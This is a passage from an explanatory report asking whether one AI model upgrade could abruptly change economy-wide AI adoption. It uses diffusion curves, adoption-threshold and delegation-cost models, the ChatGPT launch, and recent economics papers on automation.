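# Could a single model upgrade cause a sudden jump in AI deployment?

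## What the question asks and how adoption is measured

AI companies replace their models every few months, and customers can often switch to the new version with very little work. Suppose an insurer's software uses a model to draft replies to customer complaints, which employees then correct and send. An engineer switches to a new model by changing the name in the software's settings, and the drafts improve. But the same employees handle the same complaints and still read every reply, so by any ordinary measure the insurer uses AI as much as before.

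The effects over the following months are harder to predict. Managers who find the drafts reliable may stop reviewing the simple ones, or have the model handle claims as well as complaints, and their competitors may do the same. Or the managers may just use the better drafts and change nothing else. An upgrade is the release of a new version of a model that can replace an earlier one in existing products. The question is whether a single upgrade could abruptly change how widely and deeply people use AI across an economy. New technologies have usually taken years or decades to spread that far.

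The speed of adoption matters as well as its eventual extent. When a technology spreads slowly, regulators can watch the first users before writing rules, employers can retrain staff, and people who test models for dangerous behaviour can find faults while few organisations depend on them. A jump within months would remove most of that time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that yearly assessments would come too late if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. They recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities as they happen. Their example is the International AI Safety Report, whose January 2025 edition needed two updates before the end of November because capabilities had changed. This is evidence about what models can do, but it doesn't show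 whether their use can grow as fast.

### How a model reaches its users

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it changes production across the whole economy, as steam and electricity did. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, use three criteria from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg: the technology spreads to most sectors, it keeps improving and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and it makes new products and processes easier to invent. They add that most technologies have each trait to some extent, so being general-purpose is a matter of degree. They found that electricity spread more evenly across industries than information technology did, but that the price of information technology fell at least 100 times faster. AI models clearly keep improving. How widely they have spread across sectors is an empirical question, and an upgrade can affect that spread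 only through the products people use to access a model.

The model is a trained program that takes in text or images and produces more of them. Most people use one through a chat product such as ChatGPT, whose owner chooses the model. When the owner installs an upgrade, all users get it at once, perhaps without noticing. The insurer instead uses a programming interface (an API). Its software names a model in each request, so the insurer chooses when to switch. Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in 2023 that models in its API stay static unless the company announces otherwise. The software developer Simon Willison recorded the remark at a time when users were complaining that the models had got worse, and he suspected that ChatGPT itself changes much more often (Willison 2023).

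AI models often work within a harness, software that gives the model tools, files and instructions and runs it in a loop, so that it can act, receive the result and act again. For example, a coding agent is a model in a harness that writes, runs and corrects code with some autonomy. Developers can improve a harness without changing the model, and a better model may achieve little in a poor harness. The public often gets a new model, a new harness and a new price at the same time, which makes it hard to tell afterwards what people were responding to.

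### The S-curve

Whatever the route, the number of users rarely grows in a straight line. Use of a new technology typically follows an S-curve, which Geroski, in *Models of Technology Diffusion*, calls the dominant stylised fact of the field: a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off. The usual formula for it is the logistic,

share(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling (the share that will eventually adopt), b is the slope, m is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and e is the constant 2.718. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted this curve to the spread of a new type of seed across the United States, district by district, and so reduced the differences between places to differences in starting date, slope and ceiling. A slope of 1.00, as Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, explained, means that the new seed takes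 four years to go from 12 to 88 percent of the acreage. With that slope, a ceiling of 100 percent and a midpoint in year 5, the formula gives these shares:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

The share grows by about 3 percentage points between years 1 and 2 and by 23 between years 4 and 5, even though no event occurs in between and the process keeps the same three constants. Growth is faster in the middle of the curve because there are many users to learn from and still many people left to persuade.

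Hybrid seed went from 0.7 percent of Iowa's corn acreage in 1933 to 99.5 percent in 1943, according to figures in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (Sutch, 2008). A logistic curve through those two points has a slope just over 1 per year and gains about 25 percentage points in its steepest year. Someone who looked only at 1937 and 1938 might have attributed that gain to a single event, even though a smooth adoption curve can produce it.

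A change of scale removes the illusion. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(share / (K − share)) = b(t − m)

and the quantity on the left, the log-odds, rises in a straight line. On this scale the step from 5 to 12 percent is as long as the step from 50 to 73 percent. The steep middle disappears, and a real break would appear as a jump in the line or a lasting bend.

The ceiling, K, is hard to estimate early because the logistic is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth while adoption is far below its ceiling. A curve heading for 30 percent can fit the early data as well as one heading for 90, and analysts who assumed the lower ceiling would then mistake ordinary progress along the higher curve for a sudden change. Ceilings also move. Griliches expected them to rise as better hybrids came out, and hybrids did keep improving. Sutch reports that in field trials of 41 varieties one company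 introduced between 1934 and 1989, yields rose by an average of 1.16 bushels per acre a year. Despite these steady upgrades, a smooth curve with a constant ceiling still fitted nearly every district. An AI upgrade might likewise have no visible effect on an existing adoption curve. To stand out, it would have to substantially raise the ceiling, substantially steepen the slope, or start a large new curve for a use that did not exist before.

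It is hard to infer the causes of adoption from the curve's shape alone. Geroski contrasts two explanations for the shape. In the epidemic model, people adopt as they hear about the technology from existing users. In the probit model, people differ in how much they stand to gain, and each adopts once the gain exceeds the cost. In the model Frank Bass published in 1969, the chance that a remaining non-user adopts is p + qF, where F is the share who have already adopted, q is the strength of imitation, and p is the part of the chance that doesn't depend on imitation. When p is zero, the model reduces to the logistic. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many later models based on Bass's.

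Explaining an adoption curve takes evidence from outside the curve, and even the corn curve has rival explanations. Griliches attributed the differences between regions to profit. Sutch finds no clear economic advantage for hybrids as late as 1936 and credits early adoption to a government publicity campaign under Henry Wallace, the agriculture secretary, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company. Sutch attributes later adoption to the droughts of 1934 and 1936, in which one hybrid held up well. If Sutch is right, an outside shock helped to drive one of the best-known smooth curves in economics.

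### Breadth, depth and autonomy

Griliches noticed that almost no farmer planted all of his corn land with hybrid seed when he first tried it, so the share of farmers who had tried it rose well ahead of the share of acres planted with it. Measuring AI adoption requires the same distinction between breadth and depth of use, plus a third measure, autonomy. Breadth is the share of people or organisations that use AI at all. Depth is how much of their work they use it for. Autonomy is how far the system acts without a person approving each step.

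Suppose the insurer has 100 complaint handlers, and 60 of them use the model for a tenth of their work, so AI is involved in 6 percent of the department's work. After an upgrade, the same 60 people use it for half of their work. Breadth stays at 60 percent, but the share of work involving AI rises from 6 to 30 percent. If managers then stop reviewing simple replies, autonomy jumps while the other two measures stay the same. Conversely, if the remaining 40 handlers get accounts and try the model once a month, breadth reaches 100 percent with almost no effect on the work.

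Most surveys measure the breadth of adoption, with some distortion from the questionnaire itself, and would miss the changes that matter most to this insurer. Records of computer traffic come closer to measuring depth. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied the metadata of requests sent through OpenRouter, a platform that connects software to several hundred models. The requests covered more than 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write. The average input per request grew from around 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, went from a negligible share of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. Programming rose from about 11 percent of tokens to over 50 percent. A growing share of tokens also came from requests in which the model called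 an outside tool, for instance to run a search.

These are large changes for a single year, and a survey of how many people use AI would have missed almost all of them. But they are rough proxies. A longer input means more material per request, which may not mean that AI is used for more of someone's working day. A tool call suggests that the model acted through other software, but a person may still have supervised it. The shift to reasoning models partly reflects supply, since most of the newest models were reasoning models. Nearly all the growth in input length came from programming, while other kinds of request stayed about the same length. Staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote the study. Developers are overrepresented among OpenRouter's users, so the figures describe the most advanced use of AI rather than its use in a typical office.

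### Capability and adoption

A jump in model capability differs from a jump in use. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Organisations then build it into widely used products and working practices, and only later does it measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. Much disagreement in forecasting comes from confusing these stages. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. Sarma and colleagues doubt that the delay will be as long for software, which a company can distribute almost instantly.

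If capability and adoption can each either jump or carry on as before, there are four combinations.

| | Adoption jumps | Adoption stays on trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability jumps | A new model can do tasks that no earlier one could, and users hand them over within months | A much better model is available, and people go on working as they did |
| Capability stays on trend | A new product, a lower price or a modest improvement brings in a crowd of users | The ordinary upgrade: the insurer gets better drafts |

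Most upgrades probably belong in the bottom right corner. People who argue for sudden change usually have the top left in mind, and the leading candidate is the surge in coding agents after the model releases of late 2025. The bottom left is easy to overlook, but an upgrade of normal size could still cause a jump in adoption if it made a task worth handing over for many users at once.

Switching between models fits none of these categories. On OpenRouter, new open-weight models repeatedly captured a substantial share of tokens within weeks of release, and one developer, MiniMax, went from no traffic to a lot in a single quarter. Switching evidently takes little effort for customers who already have the connections in place, as it did for the insurer's engineer. But market share can shift every month without changing the growth trend in the total amount of work people give to AI.

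### Five tests for a regime change

A regime change is a large, lasting break from the earlier trend in breadth, depth or autonomy, completed within months. This report uses five tests to apply that definition.

- Size against the earlier trend: adoption ends up far above what the curve before the upgrade predicted. At the midpoint of the example curve, a rise from 50 to 56 percent in three months is exactly on schedule. A rise to 73 percent in the same three months would put adoption nine months ahead (historians of technology measure larger breaks in years of earlier progress).
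- Speed: the move to the new level takes months. Two or three years of somewhat faster growth is an acceleration, and institutions have time to respond to it.
- Breadth across sectors: the change appears in many industries and occupations.
- Persistence: the new level holds after curiosity fades and introductory offers end, for at least half a year, say.
- Attribution to one upgrade: without that particular release the change would not have come, or would have come much later.

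Growth in the steep middle of an S-curve can meet the criteria for speed, breadth across sectors and persistence, but it does not meet the criterion for size, because it was already part of the earlier trend.

An average can mislead in the sector test because one industry with high adoption can raise the figure for the whole economy. Jovanovic and Rousseau therefore use the median sector, and date the start of a technology's era to when it reaches 1 percent adoption there. That gives 1894 for electricity, whose adoption levelled off around 1929, and 1971 for information technology, which was still spreading when they wrote. Adoption can still vary widely between sectors. By 1975, six of the 62 sectors in their data had put more than 5 percent of their capital into computers and software, while some others did not adopt them substantially until after 1985. A jump confined to software companies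 would be real and worth studying, but it would not count as a jump for the whole economy under this test.

Attribution may be the hardest of the five tests. Sarma and colleagues note that four companies released major models between 17 November and 11 December 2025: Grok 4.1, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. No one could attribute a rise in use that winter to one of them from the dates alone. Better evidence would come from comparing users who received an upgrade with similar users who did not, or from products in which only the model changed. Although a change that passes the other four tests but fails this one is still a regime change, it does not show that a single upgrade can cause one.

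Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, offer a different definition. They take the share p of all deployments that each AI system has in each setting and compute the entropy −Σ p ln p, which is high when use is spread over many systems. A phase transition occurs when entropy rises faster than some critical rate, which they leave to later work to calibrate. They count the launch of ChatGPT as a phase transition, along with DeepSeek's release of a cheap Chinese model in January 2025. A more serious problem for measuring adoption is that entropy depends on how use is divided among systems, not on the total amount of use. If every user doubled their use of AI overnight, entropy would stay the same because the shares would not change. If one new model took over the whole market, entropy would fall, so the definition would not count this as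 a phase transition.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free web application on 30 November 2022. Some employees had bet on how many users it would have in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million within five days, according to an account that Willison quotes. By the end of December it had 57 million users (ITIF, *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's*, 2023). The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January (Hu, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, 2023). TikTok took about nine months to reach that number, and Instagram took two and a half years.

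The jump was clearly fast. The evidence that it was large is nearly as strong, although there was no earlier count of chatbot users from which to draw a trend. The closest thing to a forecast is the employees' bets, which were made by people who knew the product. UBS estimated the user numbers from web traffic data. The jump also seems to have lasted. An introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, refers to the company's billion users, although many later models also contributed to that total.

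The jump, however, was in breadth. ITIF also gives an average of 13 million daily users, compared with 100 million a month. Only about one in eight monthly users was active on an average day, which suggests that many people were just trying ChatGPT out. These counts don't separate students from businesses, so they can't show whether adoption was broad across sectors. As for autonomy, the original ChatGPT answered in a text box, and a person decided what to do with the answer.

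The adoption that followed ChatGPT's launch is hard to attribute to a model upgrade. OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of an existing model, InstructGPT, and as a refinement of a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. John Schulman and Jan Leike, who worked on ChatGPT, told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that it was not fundamentally more capable than its predecessors, and that developers had been able to use the same basic models through the programming interface for almost a year (Heaven, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*). Their colleague Liam Fedus told him, "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". OpenAI's Mira Murati said in an interview with Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) that the programming interface and ChatGPT offered fundamentally the same technology, perhaps with a small difference in training.

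That year of availability is about as close to a controlled comparison as this history offers. People could already use nearly the same model through a programming interface, but that required an account and some code, and the general public took little notice. Then OpenAI offered it free through a text box, and tens of millions of people began using it within weeks. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had also trained the model further for dialogue, with human trainers who wrote and ranked conversations, and this could have made it pleasant enough for ordinary people to use. The dialogue training, the text box and free access all reached the public on the same day, so their effects can't be separated exactly, but the text box and free access still seem to explain much more of the adoption than the training does.

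The launch shows that use can depart from its trend within weeks. But this happened among individuals, who only had to open a web page to use a free product. The insurer is in a different position. Companies did begin to follow quickly. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) recounts that by February 2023 Microsoft was building the technology into its Office software and its Bing search engine. But one supplier can decide to add a feature to Office, while thousands of other organisations must each decide whether to reorganise their work around it.

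### Free access and price cuts

Making a model free can cause a surge in use by itself. For most of 2025, programming made up the bulk of the traffic that xAI's models received on OpenRouter, often more than 80 percent. In late November the mix suddenly broadened to roleplay, academic questions and other subjects. Some consumer applications were offering an xAI model for free at the time, and Aubakirova and colleagues infer that these applications brought in many people who were not developers. Free access is a likelier explanation for the change than a new appeal to the general public, though an analyst with only the traffic totals might have concluded otherwise.

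Such a surge can meet the size and speed criteria without being a regime change. It fails on attribution if the model was the same before the offer began, and we can't judge its persistence until the offer ends. But if a new version costs a tenth as much to run and its developer passes the saving on, the lower price is part of the upgrade, will probably last, and should count in the upgrade's favour.

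Retention figures help to distinguish the two. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month in which they first used a given model. Of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, about 40 percent were still using it in the fifth month, well above the rate for people who started later. No group of Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick users stayed in comparable numbers. Aubakirova and colleagues propose that the first model to solve a previously unworkable task keeps the users who had that task. This is reasonable, but people who try a model in its first weeks may also be keener than those who come later, and keen users stay longer with any product. The measure also counts customers who leave a model for its successor as lost, although they may be using AI for more work than ever.

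## How a small improvement can cause a large change in use

ChatGPT attracted tens of millions of people with a model hardly better than its predecessors, mainly because it was easy to access. An ordinary upgrade improves quality but leaves access unchanged. This can also suddenly increase use if many people have been waiting for about the same level of quality.

### Adoption thresholds

The economic historian Paul David developed this idea in the 1960s to explain how the mechanical reaper, a machine for cutting grain, spread across American farms. A reaper cost the same on every farm but saved more labour on a large one, so it paid for itself only above a minimum acreage. When farm wages rose or reapers improved, that minimum fell, and farmers who had been just below it now had a reason to buy. David's explanation is an early example of the probit model.

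The same reasoning works for AI. Suppose each potential user has an adoption threshold, the lowest quality at which the model is worth using, and let F(q) be the share of users whose threshold lies below q. A model of quality q then has the share F(q) as its users, and an upgrade from q0 to q1 adds

F(q1) − F(q0)

to that share. The size of the improvement matters only through the number of thresholds that lie between the old quality and the new one.

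In an invented example, quality runs from 0 to 100, and an upgrade raises it from 75 to 85. The thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 80. The table shows the share of users at each quality for two different standard deviations (how widely the thresholds spread around the mean).

| Quality | 75 | 77 | 79 | 81 | 83 | 85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation 3 | 5% | 16% | 37% | 63% | 84% | 95% |
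| Standard deviation 10 | 31% | 38% | 46% | 54% | 62% | 69% |

With a standard deviation of 3, the upgrade takes use from about 5 to 95 percent. With a standard deviation of 10, it takes use from about 31 to 69 percent. If the developer instead delivers the same ten points in five equal releases, the largest single step, from 79 to 81, raises use by about 26 percentage points, even with the tightly bunched thresholds. With a release every three months, the rise would take a year and look like an ordinary S-curve on a graph.

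A sudden change in use therefore needs both closely clustered thresholds and a large upgrade. If thresholds are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, an upgrade of s points adds the most use when it is centred on the mean threshold. The increase is then 2Φ(s/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An upgrade of one standard deviation can add at most 38 percentage points, and one of two standard deviations at most 68.

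The effect of an upgrade also depends on the starting point. With a standard deviation of 3, an upgrade from 65 to 75 adds less than 5 percentage points, and the next one, from 75 to 85, adds 90. Someone who had seen the first upgrade would have good reason to expect little from the second. A third upgrade, from 85 to 95, adds little because almost everyone is already a user.

Thresholds usually can't be observed, but David could estimate them because farm sizes were on record. Pomfret, in *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario* (online 2010), added the whole distribution of farm sizes to David's model and reproduced the S-shaped spread of reapers in Ontario between 1850 and 1870. Adoption followed this S-curve even though better reaper design explained more of the spread than larger farms or changes in wages and prices did.

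Olmstead and Rhode (1995) dispute the model itself. A surprising number of the early buyers in their data were small farmers, and local markets and cooperative arrangements for reaper services helped the machines spread quickly. A farmer's threshold therefore depended on what he could arrange with his neighbours as well as on his own acreage. Pay-per-request pricing for AI has a similar effect, because it lets small customers buy only a small amount.

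### When a task is worth delegating

For a particular task, the threshold is a matter of cost. Suppose that running the model costs R, checking the result costs C, the result is right with probability p after the check, and a wrong result causes a loss L. If a person does the task for H, including the cost of that person's own mistakes, delegating it pays when

R + C + (1 − p) × L < H

Suppose running the model costs 5, checking costs 25, a failure costs 500 and using a human costs 100. Delegating is then cheaper only if the expected loss from failure is below 70, which requires p to be above 0.86. The insurer therefore keeps the task with its employees at a reliability of 85 percent and delegates all of it at 87 percent.

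But few tasks share that threshold. The insurer needs a reliability of only 0.30 if a failure costs 100, but 0.986 if it costs 5,000. With the other costs unchanged, an upgrade from 0.84 to 0.88 would cross the threshold only for tasks on which a failure costs between about 440 and 580. The cost of running the model makes little difference here because checking is much more expensive. Cutting the running cost by 90% lowers the required reliability only from 0.86 to 0.85.

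There is a separate threshold for using the model without a human check. Once the unchecked model fails less than 5 percent of the time, its expected loss is below 25, which is less than the check costs, so even a perfect check is not worth paying for. The insurer saves very little when the failure rate first drops below 5 percent, but human involvement in the task ends.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) builds the same comparison into a model of a whole economy. Firms give a task to AI when computing and review together cost less than human work, so the automated share of tasks is again a distribution function evaluated at a cutoff. More efficient AI raises the cutoff. But all firms draw on the same supply of computing power, so increased automation raises the price of computing, which partly reverses the rise in the cutoff.

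In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, a sudden gain in AI efficiency immediately cuts paid hours of work by 4.6 percent. The same gain spread over seven years causes a dip of about a quarter of a percent, because firms have time to expand and launch new products. They assume that the infrastructure for using AI in existing work is already in place, so the simulations fit firms that have paid for integration better than those that have not.

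### Reliability over many steps

An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone sees the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure spoils the job, then a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The last column of this table gives the longest job whose probability of success stays above the 0.86 required in the example.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Longest job above 0.86 |
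| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 36% | 2 steps |
| 0.98 | 67% | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 82% | 15 steps |
| 0.995 | 90% | 30 steps |
| 0.999 | 98% | 150 steps |

When the success rate per step rises from 0.95 to 0.99, a test of single steps would show a gain of only four percentage points, but the longest job worth delegating grows from 2 steps to 15. This is one possible explanation for programmers' reports that coding agents crossed a threshold in late 2025. The table is arithmetic, however, and doesn't measure any real agent. An agent that tests its own code can fix some of its mistakes, so long jobs are more feasible than the table suggests. Errors are also rarely independent, since an agent that misreads the request at the start will probably get most of the later steps wrong.

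The cost of failure matters as much as its frequency. Suppose the insurer's check catches every failure, and the only cost of a failure is another attempt. With a 0.95 chance of success at each step, a 20-step job takes about 2.8 attempts on average. At 30 per attempt, the total is about 84, which is less than the human cost of 100 even though nearly two in three attempts fail.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, base a theory on retries of this kind. A firm can let AI do a chain of consecutive steps and have a worker check only the last. A longer chain fails more often but needs fewer checks. In one of their examples, two of three steps take less of the worker's time if the worker does them than if AI does, when each step is considered separately. Yet the plan that takes the least time overall gives all three to AI. The chain succeeds on only about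 26 percent of attempts, but it still takes just 15.6 units of the worker's time, against 35.4 for the best step-by-step assignment, because checking the result is so quick.

Chains also make a firm's response to better AI uneven. Another example in the paper has one step that is easy for AI and one that is hard, with AI quality measured from 0 to 1. The firm uses no AI below 0.5, uses it for only the easy step from 0.5 to about 0.92, and uses it for both steps above that. Improving AI quality from 0.60 to 0.90 therefore doesn't change which steps AI does, while improving it from 0.90 to 0.93 leads the firm to use AI for the hard step too.

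The firm has little reason to hurry, though, because both arrangements cost the same at the switching point. In this example, reorganising saves about 7 percent at a quality of 0.93 and more than half at 0.99. A firm that finds reorganisation disruptive would wait until quality was well past the threshold, and firms that differ in how disruptive they find it would switch at different times.

Demirer and colleagues also looked for chains in existing AI use. They combined records of how people use the chatbot Claude with lists of tasks for more than 850 occupations and with 525 groups of documented business processes. The steps people give to AI are next to each other more often than would happen by chance, and a step is more likely to go to AI when its neighbours do. This supports the idea of chains, but the data are a snapshot, so they can't show whether firms reorganise suddenly when quality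 crosses a threshold.

### Two models of abrupt switching

Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, study one worker with a fixed amount of time and attention. An AI tool produces a fixed mix of tasks, and supervising it takes some of the worker's time. The tool is most useful if its mix matches the tasks of which the worker most needs more, which may differ from the tasks that fill the day. Koren and colleagues express the mismatch as an angle φ and prove that the worker adopts the tool when

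χ cos φ > ϱ

where χ is the tool's output per unit of supervision, and ϱ is the value of what the worker could produce alone in the same time. A perfectly matched tool has an angle of zero, so the worker adopts it as soon as χ exceeds ϱ. A more capable tool can be useful despite a worse match, up to an angle of arccos(ϱ/χ).

This limit widens very fast at first. When χ is 1 percent above ϱ, the worker accepts tools up to 8 degrees away from the ideal mix. The limit rises to 16 degrees at 4 percent and 25 degrees at 10 percent. Just above the threshold, the angle grows with the square root of the excess capability. Koren and colleagues suggest this could help explain rapid waves of adoption when a technology goes from not quite good enough to just good enough.

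The result is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. First, it concerns only the range of tools a worker would use at all. The paper also proves that the amount of use can be tiny just above the threshold, so the range could jump while the amount of use hardly changed. Second, the steep growth is in the angle, and the number of useful tools inside that angle may grow more slowly. If tools were spread evenly over all possible mixes of N kinds of task, the number within reach would grow roughly with the angle to the power N − 1. For three kinds of task, that number would grow roughly in proportion to the excess capability, and for more than three it would grow slowly at first.

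A worker uses the tool for part of the work once it passes one threshold, and relies on it completely once it passes a higher one. The range between the two thresholds is narrow in flexible jobs, such as consulting or software, and wide in rigid ones, such as medicine or aviation. A worker who already has an AI tool needs more from a new one, because it must beat the old tool as well as unaided work. The model leaves out employers' rules and other obstacles inside firms, and it holds the worker's job fixed.

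Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, look at the employer's decision and reach a starker conclusion. They add a penalty for risk to the cost of each worker and each AI system. The risks of AI include errors, legal exposure and damage to the firm's reputation. AI gets a task when

C′ + λR′ < C + λR

where C′ and R′ are the cost and risk of AI, C and R are those of the human, and λ is the organisation's sensitivity to risk. They prove that the cheapest choice is to give the whole task to one or the other, and that small changes in cost or risk have no effect unless they reverse the inequality. An upgrade could therefore trigger a switch by making AI safer, even if it made it no cheaper.

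From this, Banerjee and Singh predict long periods of almost no adoption followed by rapid diffusion, rather than smooth S-curves. Their proof doesn't fully support that prediction, because it covers a single organisation and the prediction is about a whole population. They also note that abrupt switching depends on linear costs and the absence of other constraints, and that with nonlinear costs the change can be gradual. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) gives an example in which a firm chooses how accurate an AI system to pay for. If the last gains in accuracy cost more than the labour they save, the firm chooses a less accurate system and automates only part of the task.

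### From one user to a whole economy

Total use can rise smoothly even when each individual switches abruptly. In the opening example, every user switches completely at a single point, but total use rises gradually when the standard deviation is 10. Demirer and colleagues derive a version of this result for production. Each firm in their model uses human work and AI in fixed proportions, but firms differ in how well they can use AI. As costs change, more or fewer firms find AI worthwhile, so the economy shifts smoothly between human work and AI. This result also depends on an assumption that ability is spread across firms in a particular way.

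Thresholds could also be bunched within industries but not across them. Imagine ten industries of equal size, each with a standard deviation of 3, whose mean thresholds are 60, 65, 70 and so on up to 105. An upgrade from 75 to 85 raises use by 90 percentage points in the industry with a mean of 80, and from 35 to 55 percent in the economy as a whole. The ten-point upgrades before and after it also add 20 percentage points each to overall use, mostly in other industries. National figures therefore show a steady trend even though use jumps within each industry.

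*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) provides some evidence on how AI progress is spread across tasks. Experienced workers judged model answers to thousands of typical work tasks, and success fell relatively little as tasks got longer. This suggests that success improves on tasks of all lengths together, like a rising tide, and the paper takes it as a sign of more gradual automation. If success had dropped sharply with length, each improvement would have carried tasks of a certain length from failure to success almost at once, like a crashing wave.

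Use can still jump when success rates rise gradually across many tasks. If the rates rise together and the tasks all need the same reliability, the tasks become worth delegating at the same time. Use grows gradually only if the required reliability varies, as it does when failures are far more serious on some tasks than on others. The paper projects that by 2030 models will complete most of the tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97 percent of the time. That would be enough for the task that needs 86 percent reliability, but not for the one that needs 98.6 percent.

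### What could bring thresholds together

Tasks that depend on each other can have a common threshold, because if one goes wrong, good work on the rest is worth little. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a programmer whose code only partly works. Economists call this kind of work O-ring production, after a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, who took the name from the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger.

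Suppose that settling a claim at the insurer means reading documents, making a decision and writing a letter, and that a model does these tasks correctly 99, 80 and 99 percent of the time. It then settles the whole claim correctly 78 percent of the time. An upgrade that improves only the decision, from 80 to 97 percent, raises this to 95 percent. The insurer can now hand over all three tasks, two of which the model could already do. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) similarly concludes from a formal model that firms may have to automate tasks in bundles, so their decisions come in jumps even when quality improves smoothly.

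The same dependence can keep people in the job. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating some of a worker's tasks leaves more time for the rest and makes them more valuable, so the worker's income can rise. A firm may therefore have people concentrate on the weakest link for a long time.

O-ring production causes the tasks within a job to be automated together, but different jobs may be held back by different model weaknesses. For example, insurers waiting for better judgement and architects waiting for better drawings will automate at different times. But a single upgrade could be enough for both if they are waiting for a model that reliably detects its own mistakes.

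Imitation can cause a jump even when thresholds vary widely. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot alone, one will join a single rioter, one will join two, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up rioting. If someone who needs two companions replaces the person who needs one, the riot stops at one person, although the two crowds are almost identical. A movement's critical mass is the number of participants beyond which it keeps growing by itself.

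Adding imitation to the threshold model gives

x = F(q + bx)

where x is the share of people who use AI and b is the strength of imitation. Take thresholds with a mean of 80 and the wide standard deviation of 10. Suppose that each additional 10 percent of colleagues who use the model lowers a person's threshold by 4 points, perhaps because they can show how it works and vouch for the results. This makes b equal to 40. At a quality of 63, use settles at 9 percent. At 64 it has no resting place until it reaches 99 percent. A one-point improvement, which would add only about one percentage point without imitation, eventually brings in nearly everyone.

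But the change can take a long time. If people reconsider once a month, use is only 22 percent after a year and 32 percent after 16 months. It then climbs to 94 percent in five months. By then, developers would have released several newer models, and observers would probably credit one of those with the surge. A ten-point upgrade, from 63 to 73, would instead take use to 78 percent in two months and 99 percent in three. When imitation is strong, a small upgrade can therefore cause a large change in use, but a fast change that people can trace to one upgrade still requires a large upgrade or very quick imitation.

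The jump also depends on how strong the influence is. If b is below about 25 in this example, imitation makes the curve steeper but doesn't cause a jump. Other effects of growing use can add to b or offset it. Banerjee and Singh point out that spreading the cost of training a model over more deployments lowers the cost for everyone, which could set off a cascade. Scarce computing power has the opposite effect. In Esposito and Zhang's model, each firm that automates a task makes it slightly more expensive for the next firm to do so.

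## The argument from infrastructure already built

Many organisations may want a better model at the same time and still need years to put it to work, because each has to connect it to its data, write its instructions and train its staff. An organisation that already uses an earlier model has done much of this. The argument that such organisations could suddenly use AI much more has four premises:

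1. Many organisations have built integration around an earlier model: the software connections, data access, permissions and working practices that let them use it.
2. A new model fits this integration at low cost.
3. The new model passes the adoption threshold for many more tasks.
4. Managers notice the improvement and let the model do those tasks.

If all four are true, use can rise as fast as organisations can change a setting and relax some rules, because most of the usual delay passed while they were integrating the weaker model.

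Suppose that 60 percent of firms have connected AI to their systems and give it 5 percent of the tasks that might suit it. If all firms are the same size, AI does 3 percent of these tasks across the economy. If an upgrade then leads the same firms to give it 40 percent, the overall share rises to 24 percent with no new adopters. If AI use spread as fast as hybrid corn did in Iowa, a rise from 3 to 24 percent would take a little over two years. With the old model, connecting all the remaining firms would have raised the share only to 5 percent.

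The jump shrinks quickly if some firms fail to meet the conditions. Suppose that only half of the connected firms have integration that could take on more work, that half of those switch models within six months, and that managers allow the extra work in half of the firms that switch. The gain falls to an eighth, from 21 percentage points to 2.6, and AI does 5.6 percent of the tasks. The corn curve would reach that share in about eight months anyway. But firms that meet one condition are probably more likely to meet the others. If the same half of the connected firms meets all three, the overall share rises to 13.5 percent, which would still be a large jump.

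### Building now or waiting

Rapid progress gives firms a reason to put off integrating AI, since the next AI model may make today's system obsolete. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) studies this choice with a real-options model, which values the freedom to postpone an investment. A firm can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. In the next period, a new AI model of uncertain capability arrives, and a firm that ran a pilot or waited can then decide whether to deploy.

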